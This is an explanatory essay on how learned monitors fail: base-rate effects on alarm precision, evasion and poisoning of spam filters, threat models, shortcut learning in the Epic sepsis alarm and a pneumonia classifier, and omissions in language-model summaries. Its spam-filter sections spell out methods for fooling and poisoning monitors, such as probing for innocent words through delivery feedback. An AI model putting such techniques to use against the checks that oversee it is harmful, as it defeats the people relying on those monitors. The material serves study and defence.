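# How learned classifiers, anomaly detectors and summarisers fail as monitors, by accident and under attack

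## What learned monitors do, and two ways they go wrong

A learned monitor is a machine-learning system that reads a stream of observations and reports which ones deserve attention. Hospitals run these monitors on patient records, companies on network traffic, and mail providers on every incoming message, because there is too much data for people to read. They are "learned" in that a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its output fits past examples, instead of a programmer writing the rules by hand. The fitted model then handles new cases.

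The most familiar type is the classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to assign an input to a category. An email spam filter, for example, learns from messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate, then sorts new mail into those categories. An anomaly detector needs no labelled examples of trouble. It learns what is normal and flags what departs from it, as when a bank holds up a card payment from a country where the cardholder has never shopped. It can catch new kinds of fraud, but it can also flag harmless behaviour that is unusual, such as shopping on a holiday abroad. A summariser turns many observations into a short written account for a person to act on, as when a phone reduces forty unread messages from a family chat to two lines. It doesn't usually raise an alarm, but an omission can do the same damage as a missed alarm. If the summary leaves out that grandmother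 is on an earlier train, nobody will be at the station to meet her when she arrives.

Monitors fail in two broad ways. In an oversimplification error, the monitor relies on too few cues or leaves out something important, without anyone trying to make it fail. In an adversarial error, someone has arranged the evidence to mislead the monitor. The same model can make both kinds of error, and they may look identical in a single incident, but they require different tests. The difference is easiest to see once we know how a monitor decides to raise an alarm.

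### From a score to an alarm

A classifier or anomaly detector normally computes a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a set threshold. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, describes a spam model that gives each message a score between 0 and 1. If one message scores 0.99 and another 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and correct alarms, so whoever sets it is choosing between more false alarms and more missed spam.

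Three ratios describe how well this works:

- Recall is the share of the sought events that the monitor reports.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Recall looks only at the hostile events and the false-positive rate only at the harmless ones. Precision mixes the two groups, so it also depends on something outside the monitor, the base rate: how common the sought event is among everything the monitor sees. (Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is close to useless for rare events. In the example in Google's *Classification*, another page of the course, the event occurs 1% of the time and a model that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.)

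Suppose a monitor sees a million events, of which 100 are hostile. It has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which sounds excellent.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor catches 99 of the 100 hostile events but also raises 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is 99 divided by 10,098, a little under 1%. Perfect recall would barely help, since it would add only one correct alarm. Cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, would raise precision to about one half. If one event in ten were hostile, about 92% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Precision measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to precision in another.

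Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins to computer systems. He began with a medical test that has the same rates as the table. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 is ill. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease, which he said surprised him too.

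Axelsson then imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. When he compared published test results with this requirement, the anomaly detectors' false-positive rates were all at least ten times too high, while a few other systems came close. He acknowledged that his figures for the site were assumptions, but changing them probably wouldn't make a 1% false-positive rate acceptable. For half the alarms to be real at that rate, roughly 10,000 of the million records would have to be hostile, instead of the 20 he assumed.

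The share of alarms that are false matters because a person has to read the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he drew on research on operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most people have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He also cited a 1948 source for the advice that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during the working day, when the guards are used to false alarms and slow to react.

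### Average cases and worst cases

Oversimplification errors can at least be counted. The monitor's owner can keep a batch of past cases out of training, run the monitor on them and count its mistakes. If the batch is representative of the cases the monitor will handle, the count is a fair forecast of how often it will err in use. The forecast can be wrong if the data change over time, which is called drift, or if the model has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. A bad forecast can still be corrected with better data and a new count.

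When a monitor faces an opponent, its error rate on ordinary inputs no longer predicts how often it will fail, and better data of the same kind cannot fix this. Let f(x) be the monitor's verdict on an input x, and y the right answer. Without an opponent, the quantity to estimate is the probability that f(x) ≠ y for an x drawn from ordinary use. With an opponent, it is the probability that *some* version x′ that the opponent can make from x gets the wrong verdict. The first probability measures average performance and the second measures the worst case, so a monitor can do very well on one and very badly on the other.

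In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) ran 10,075 of his own emails through a standard spam filter. It caught 99.80% of the spam and misfiled 0.06% of the legitimate mail. It missed about seven of 3,417 spams, too few for a user to complain about. But if a spammer can work out what those seven had in common, he can write the rest of his spam to match, and the 99.80% catch rate would no longer hold.

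Researchers also keep the two problems apart. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) places failures such as inaccuracy outside the field and uses the field's terms only for cases with an attacker.

### Evasion, and the spam filter as its first test case

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained monitor misjudges it. For example, a toy spam filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold of 2. If a message contains three suspicious words with weights 3, 2 and 1, the total is 6 and the filter blocks it.

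The spammer now leaves the sales pitch alone and adds three harmless words, say "minutes", "agenda" and "Tuesday", with weights −2, −1.5 and −1. The new total is 6 − 2 − 1.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the message passes. A human reader would see the same advertisement with three extra words at the bottom.

The weights in the filters of the early 2000s came mostly from a method with the name naive Bayes. For each word, the weight is the logarithm of a ratio:

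weight(word) = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

A word that occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail has a ratio of 20 and a weight of about 3 (in natural logarithms). A word that occurs in 2% of spam and 15% of legitimate mail has a weight of about −2. The method is called naive because it treats each word as independent evidence, given the type of message. A message's score is then the sum of its words' weights, plus a constant for how common spam is overall, which can go into the threshold. This works surprisingly well on ordinary mail, but because the score is a sum, enough innocent words will outweigh even the most damning sales pitch.

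People disagreed about whether spammers could exploit this in practice. Graham-Cumming noticed that companies selling other kinds of filter tended to think the trick worked, while people with a Bayesian filter of their own tended to think it didn't. Paul Graham, who had popularised Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that the really innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of friends and the terms of a trade. These differ from person to person, and a spammer can't know them.

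At a conference at MIT in 2004, Graham-Cumming reported two attacks on POPFile, the filter project he belonged to. In the first, he padded spam with random words, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. In the second, each message carried a remote image that signalled to the sender when the message had arrived, and a second filter learned from the results which padding had worked. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a short list of words that would carry a spam past the filter. The list included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and a participant in *spam classification breaker*, a 2004 discussion on python.org, guessed that he might once have stayed at a Marriott in Berkshire for a conference. Graham was therefore right that the useful words are personal, but wrong that a spammer could not find them, provided the spammer could see what got through. Blocking remote images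 removes that feedback, and Graham-Cumming himself judged the attack impractical.

In August of the same year, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the contest mathematically as a game. The owner of the filter loses something when spam gets in and much more when legitimate mail is filtered out. The spammer gains from each spam that gets in and loses something with each change he makes to it. He looks for the set of changes that brings the score under the threshold with the smallest total loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units from a delivered spam and lost 1 for each added word.

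The test collection held 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams, and all 481 once the spammer could add words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that works out which spams the spammer would have turned into a given innocent-looking message, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. Against added words, this filter missed 93 spams and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the new one missed 164.

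The assumptions explain much of the recovery from 481 to 93. The spammer knows the filter's weights, the filter's designer knows the spammer's costs, and the spammer does not suspect that the designer is anticipating him. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the added-words version of the game for several rounds, it never settled. Words that helped disguise spam in one round became suspicious in the next, so spammers dropped them, and the words became good disguises again. This is also why Dalvi and colleagues insisted that an opponent is more than a case of drift. Methods for drift allow the data to change over time, but they don't account for changes made in response to the filter.

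In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows everything about a filter, and asked how much an attacker could learn about it from outside. For a companion study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The maximum-entropy filter also adds up weights, but its weights are chosen to separate the two classes as well as possible. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many added "good words" would get half of the blocked spam through.

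| What the attacker can do | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public text, no feedback | 112 | 149 |
| Send a few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Send 60,000 to 70,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The guesses in the top row are the best of several that Lowd and Meek tried, and they came from comparing word frequencies in ordinary English with those in public collections of spam. Random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Guessing worked because these were global filters, with one set of weights for all users. Words that are innocent for everybody are much easier to guess than words that are innocent for one person, so the result is consistent with Graham's point about personal vocabulary.

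The right-hand column is the more instructive one. On ordinary mail the maximum-entropy filter was clearly better, with 31% fewer missed spams at the same false-positive rate. Against an attacker who could send test messages it was clearly worse, because it put very large weights on some words, and a large negative weight is a gift to anyone who finds it. Someone choosing between the filters on average performance would have picked the one that falls to nine words. (Both filters ran at a false-positive rate of 10%, far too high for a real mailbox. Lowd and Meek blamed part of it on users' labelling mistakes, and found that filters set to 5% were easier still to fool.)

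The only defence that worked for Lowd and Meek was frequent retraining. Before retraining, the strongest attack made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter more than 99% less. After they added altered spams, labelled as spam, to the training data, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. This is an early instance of adversarial training, which means training a model on correctly labelled inputs that were altered to fool it. The test was easy because the retrained filters faced more of the same attack they had just trained on. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

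Spammers also had options that neither Dalvi's game nor Lowd and Meek's word lists included. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of adversarial machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount that around 2005 spammers began to put the whole message inside a picture, which left word filters with no words to count. Filter makers added software that reads text out of images. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep bots out.

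### Poisoning the same filter

Retraining has a weakness of its own: the people who send the mail also supply the next round of training data. Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a monitor learns. (Graham-Cumming's title used the word more loosely, for padding a spam as well. In current usage, which NIST follows, evasion happens after training, and poisoning changes what the training produces.)

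In the toy filter, "minutes" has a weight of −2 because it occurs in 2% of spam and 15% of legitimate mail. Suppose an attacker sends many junk messages containing "minutes". The user correctly marks them as spam, and the filter retrains on them. The word's weight rises to zero once it occurs in 15% of spam. At 30% the weight is about +0.7, and a committee secretary starts to find her colleagues' mail in the spam folder. Every label in the training data is correct, and the damage comes from the attacker's choice of which messages to send.

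Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tried this on SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter. Their attack messages each contained tens of thousands of common words. Adding 101 of them to a training set of 10,000 messages, about 1%, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Most people would then switch the filter off, which lets in all the spam. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were so long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the real mail together. Their length could have helped a provider detect them.

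Two years earlier Graham-Cumming had poisoned a filter in the opposite direction, to let spam in. He flooded it with one-word junk messages, each with a different made-up word, so that every real spam word looked rarer. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 extra spams delivered. Nelson and colleagues needed only 101 messages, less because of skill than because making a filter useless took far fewer messages than making it let more spam through unnoticed.

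Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and discards any message that noticeably worsens the results on known mail. In a small trial, it caught all the dictionary-sized attack messages and discarded no ordinary spam. It failed against a narrower attack, in which the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending junk containing words the bid will probably use. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages. The defence missed this attack because it affects a message that has not arrived yet and does not worsen the results on known mail. Anomaly detectors are similarly exposed, and Axelsson had already listed among their drawbacks that an attacker may teach the system to treat his activities as normal.

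### Threat models

The spammers in these experiments have differed in nearly every respect, so calling a filter "secure" means nothing without saying which of them it is secure against. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and Roli call these the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

The attacker may want to get his own messages through while everything else works normally, or to ruin the monitor for its users, as in the 36% result. He may care about a single target, like the rival bid, or about any mail at all. Capability covers whether he can alter the training data or only the inputs to a finished model, and what he must leave intact. A spammer, for example, needs his message to still sell something.

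Studies differ most in how much the attacker knows. White-box access means full knowledge of the model's internals. Dalvi's spammer had it, and so does an attacker who can compute directly which small changes to a picture will most change an image classifier's score. Black-box access means access only to the model's answers, which Graham-Cumming's spammer got through remote images. Lowd and Meek's guesser had even less, only public text and no answers from the model. Biggio and Roli warn that a black-box attacker still knows something about the model. Anyone attacking a spam filter knows that it sorts mail, that it probably looks at words, and roughly what sort of mail it trained on. They can often train a substitute model and practise on that.

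White-box tests estimate the worst case, in which an attacker can read the provider's weights. Few real spammers can do this, but secrets leak, and nobody can know how long a monitor will stay safe if its safety depends on keeping its details secret. A failed white-box attack doesn't prove that the monitor is safe, however, because the attack may simply have been a poor one.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, reviewed the defences of the preceding years and found quite a few that had held up until somebody attacked them specifically. The attacker has an advantage because he moves second. A detector trained to recognise known attacks tends to do well on those and badly on a new one. Miller and colleagues find it plausible that an attacker knows the classifier,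 but less plausible that he also knows the details of a separate detector running beside it, so they do not think every test should assume the attacker knows everything.

How much capability to assume an attacker has is a judgement about the world, and no available theorem settles it. NIST notes that cryptographers can often prove a system secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods. Most defences are used because they seem to work, which in practice means they have survived the attacks tried so far.

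## A hospital sepsis alarm: error with no opponent

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and clinicians miss many cases. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software keeps the patient records of more than half of US hospitals, released an alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model. Patients don't try to evade the alarm the way spammers try to evade a spam filter, but it still missed two thirds of the cases in its first published outside test.

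Every 15 minutes the model turned a patient's record (age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures) into a score from 0 to 100. It used penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted cues much as the maximum-entropy spam filter did. Each hospital chose a threshold, and a score above it alerted a doctor or nurse. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals started using it before anyone outside the company had published a test of it.

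### The first outside test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran that test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. For every adult stay at the University of Michigan's hospital over about ten months, they compared the model's scores with their own definition of sepsis, which combined public-health surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes and signs of organ dysfunction. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. At an alarm threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the counts were as follows.

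| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model had 33% recall and 12% precision, and it flagged 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, that number would have been 109 if staff had re-examined patients each time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

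Wong and his colleagues also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Clinicians mostly acted before the alarm. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom it missed, 60% still got antibiotics in good time. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 had not. The model therefore found about a fifth of the patients who had not been treated in time, which is poor for a tool meant to catch what people overlook. Those 183 are also 7% of all the patients with sepsis, a figure that is easily mistaken for the share of neglected patients found.

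Epic cited the same 183 patients in its defence, saying the model would probably have kept them from being overlooked. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports a statement in which the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that comes before real use. Epic also told the Pew Charitable Trusts, for *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, that the researchers had defined sepsis differently.

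Epic's complaint about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered recall below 33%, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC of 0.63. Epic's complaint about definitions is stronger and explains much of the large difference between the two sides' numbers.

### Why the developer's figures looked better

Epic used billing codes to label which past patients had sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals bill differently and that the model had learned to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". He did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

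Suppose a patient becomes confused at two in the afternoon and a doctor orders antibiotics at six. If sepsis is defined as starting when the antibiotics are ordered, an alarm at five counts as an hour's warning, even though the patient has been ill since two. If no doctor ever notices the sepsis, the data may record the patient as never having had it.

The inputs had a related problem. Doctors who suspect sepsis order a blood culture, which is a test for bacteria in the blood. The order therefore predicts sepsis very well, but an alarm that depends on it gives the doctor no new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues checked for this with 77,000 adult patients at Michigan, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. Most of the model's apparent skill came from data that reflected what staff were already doing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports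 that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time across the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only those from before a blood culture.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported recall of 14.7%, precision of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

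The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more people with several illnesses at once, according to a comparison of nine hospitals that the university described in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Those hospitals have the most to gain from an alarm. A 2026 meta-analysis put the model's average AUC across outside tests at 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

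Drift was another problem. The model was trained on data from patients seen from 2013 to 2015, and during the COVID-19 pandemic hospitals filled with a different population. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) reports that the news site STAT found the model's predictive value had dropped significantly as patients changed. The definition of sepsis also changed. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that Sepsis-3, now a standard international definition, did not exist when it developed the first model.

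### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

The blood-culture order is a shortcut, or close to one, but with proprietary software it is hard to establish exactly which cues determined the predictions. Researchers who train their own model can examine this in detail, and the classic example comes from chest X-rays.

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, against roughly 1% at each of the other two. The team trained an image classifier on combined NIH and Mount Sinai images. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

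To find out why, they trained a second network to identify the hospital instead of the disease. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It recognised the hospital partly from the small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right.

Knowing which hospital an image came from helps a great deal in predicting pneumonia in such a pool. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets an AUC of 0.861. The trained classifier had a lower AUC in Indiana, where this rule doesn't help because all the images come from one network.

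This is suggestive, but hospitals differ in many ways, and the drop might have had another cause. So the team resampled the training images until the two hospitals differed only in how common pneumonia was. When the rates were equal, the model did as well in Indiana as at the two training hospitals. A tenfold difference in rates made the shortcut more useful, and the model's score rose at the training hospitals, where its developers would test it, but not in Indiana.

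### Simplicity bias

The lungs in those X-rays also showed evidence of pneumonia. One explanation for why a network would still use the hospital as a cue is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use the simplest predictive cue and ignore others.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data in which they could rank the cues by simplicity. In their picture experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so the network could use either half to tell the two classes apart, but the digits were far easier to distinguish than the vehicles.

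The networks scored almost perfectly on new images of the same kind. The researchers then scrambled one half of each image at a time, so that it no longer matched the class. Scrambling the photographs left accuracy near 100%, but scrambling the digits reduced it to about 50%, no better than guessing. The networks had learned almost nothing usable about cars and trucks, although every training image contained one.

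One common explanation is that training changes a network only in response to its errors. Learning the digit removes nearly all the errors early on, so further training does little to make the network use the photograph. But in the paper's other experiments, on artificial numerical data, the bias was stronger. Networks used only the simplest cue even when it was *less* reliable than a complicated one, so they did worse than they could have on ordinary test data. Both combining several networks and adversarial training could fail to correct this.

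Those data sets were extreme and purpose-built, and real cues seldom split neatly into two halves. Later work is more reassuring for images but more worrying for records. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a learning procedure to redesign the small mathematical function inside each artificial neuron, which influences how simple a solution the network tends towards. For image classification, the best designs were nearly identical to the standard ones. For tables of data, and for tasks with known shortcuts, designs that favour more complex solutions did better. Hospital records are mostly tables, but neither version of Epic's model is a neural network, so these results apply to it only loosely.

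### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with a large set of small decision trees, adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Three large evaluations came out in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned the model locally. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues) tested a locally trained copy in nine hospitals around Boston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and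 colleagues) tested the version without local training in three other hospitals. The table gives their results per hospital encounter, using the Sepsis-3 definition.

| Study | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

This is a real improvement on the original model, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14% at the same recall in the four systems in the first row. The new model also depends less on the staff's suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

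Dutta's team likewise reported no significant loss before clinicians recognised the illness, but one of their own results suggests that the old problem may not have gone away completely. With only the scores from before the first order for lactate, a substance in the blood that doctors measure when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A second measure, which summarises precision across thresholds, rose at the same time, so performance didn't fall on every measure.

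The labels also depend on what clinicians did. The four-system study counted a patient as having Sepsis-3 only if the patient had both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated was therefore counted as not having sepsis, and the model was scored as correct for not raising an alarm.

### Alarm fatigue

A precision of 11% to 26% means that most alarms are still false, largely because sepsis is rare. Staff can stop trusting such an alarm, as the power-station operators in Axelsson's sources did. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. Results per encounter understate the load on staff, since a patient gets a new score every 15 minutes.

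Tuttle's group scored the same stays both ways. Per stay, they took each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score of the whole visit. This discards false alarms that came earlier in a septic patient's stay, and no doctor at the bedside could make that selection, because it requires knowing when sepsis will begin. When the group instead checked at each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and precision fell to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one. (Locally trained copies did better on broadly similar tests. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84.)

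Muting a patient's alarm for some hours after it goes off reduces the number of alarms. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They think that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced later alarms that would have been useful.

### What the remedies catch

Testing a model at new sites before trusting it is standard advice, but it is not enough on its own. It worked for the pneumonia classifier, whose problem showed up only when it was tested in Indiana. The first sepsis model was also tested at a new site, in Michigan, but its 87% was flattering because the test included scores from after treatment had begun. An outside test also has to measure whether the alarm comes early enough to change what anyone does.

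Breaking results down by subgroup reveals failures that an average hides. At the single threshold in Tuttle's study, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases overall, but 67% among patients over 69 and 35% among those under 34. It wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients without sepsis and under 1% of the younger ones. The four-system study found no such gaps by race or sex beyond what differences in sepsis rates would explain.

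A separate Epic model for children did worse. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports a study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York, in which the model caught 36% of cases overall and 22% among Black children, with a precision of 3%. Epic replied that the study and the model used different criteria for sepsis. There were only 189 cases in all, so the figure for Black children must be based on a few dozen at most, a common weakness of subgroup results for rare events.

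The threshold clearly needs to be adjusted locally. To reach 60% recall, the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37, so one borrowed from another hospital could be badly off. It is less clear whether retraining the whole model helps as much. The version without local training scored 0.86 per stay, within the range of the tuned versions, but the hourly results favour local training, and none of the three studies ran both versions on the same patients. Retraining also can't correct bad labels. If a hospital's doctors habitually miss sepsis in some kind of patient, a model trained on its records will learn to miss it too.

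Dutta's and Tuttle's teams both ran silent trials, in which the model scores real patients but staff don't see the results. This keeps the alarms from affecting the measurement, because an alarm that staff can see may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that later count as proof of sepsis. The four health systems in the other study could not run a silent trial because they already relied on the alarms for care.

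However, a silent trial by design cannot show whether alarms help patients. Dutta's team knew of one study of Epic's model that pointed to fewer deaths, but it was a before-and-after comparison with a high risk of bias. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared a rival system from Johns Hopkins University in May 2026. Its developers credit it with nearly 20% fewer deaths, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026).

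### When somebody finds the shortcut

A sepsis alarm can still work if it relies on some shortcuts, as long as the cue and the illness keep occurring together. An opponent can deliberately make one appear without the other. In Shah's pictures, changing the digit above a truck from one to zero is enough to make the network call the truck a car. Someone who wanted the pneumonia classifier to pass a diseased lung might largely succeed by altering the corner marker, which is much easier than disguising the disease.

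For an attacker who must weigh the drawbacks of every change, as Dalvi's spammer did, a shortcut is often the easiest thing to alter, because he can do so without giving up anything he cares about. The owner may not know the cue is there, since it raises the score on ordinary test data. Researchers looked for such a cue in a commercial antivirus product, found one, and used it to make known malware pass as harmless.

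## Written summaries of patient and disaster data

A doctor who doubts the single number produced by a sepsis alarm can open the patient's record, but people read a written summary so that they don't have to open the record. Most summarisers are now large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to write in reply to an instruction, called a prompt.

Writing a summary means choosing what matters to the reader and conveying how certain it is. A nurse who looks after thirty people in their own homes wants to know that one of them had high blood pressure all afternoon, but not that he opened the fridge at nine. If only one reading was high and the cuff may have slipped, she needs to know that too. Simplicity bias makes a network drop cues during training, but a summariser chooses what to leave out every time it writes.

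### Why omissions are hard to notice

An omission from a summary is harder to catch than a false statement, which a reader can find odd or check against the record. To find an omission, the reader would have to search the record without knowing what to look for, which is the work the summary should have saved.

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries that Epic's software had written from patients' notes. They made 71 positive comments. They reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source) or other errors only 5 times. One summary left out that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes mentioned it. The count of omissions is probably too low, since the physicians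 could report only the ones they noticed.

The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only a few thousand words at a time, so some notes didn't fit. However, a larger study also found that omissions were more common than hallucinations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Of the hallucinations, 44% could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care.

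Newer models seem to invent less. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research papers with no hallucinations in 75 answers. They still left things out, and the models tested tended to leave out the same things. A second model may therefore fail to catch what the first one missed.

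### A blood pressure of 177

Counting a summary's omissions requires knowing what it should have contained. In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked this out for people with dementia who live at home with sensors. Their data cover 56 people and 2,803 patient-days. A patient-day is one person's readings for one day, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, sleep and movement between rooms. The team set aside 100 patient-days for testing.

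Fixed rules then produced a list of events for each day. A reading outside a normal range counted as an abnormality, for example a heart rate below 50 or above 90, or a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) above 140. Readings that stayed out of range for at least 30 minutes counted as a duration event. An event counted towards a summary's recall only if the summary named the vital sign and described it as abnormal.

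| What the model received | Model | Abnormality recall | Duration recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings as text | Four small open models | 0–2.1% | 0% |
| Averages, extremes and abnormality flags | The same four | 18.8–36.7% | 0–60% |
| Plotted charts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% |

Long lists of numbers are hard for small models, and doing the arithmetic for them helped a lot. But even with the abnormal values flagged, the best of the four left out nearly two thirds of the events.

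The experiment can't show that summarisers should work from charts, because it can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the model. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro saw charts, it was never given the numbers, and it is a much stronger model than the other four. The prompt for raw readings also gave no normal ranges, while the prompt for charts gave the ranges and included an instruction to write "Abnormally High", the kind of wording the scoring counted. A summary that gave a pressure of 177 without calling it high would have counted as a miss. The duration results are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that there were only about five such events to find.

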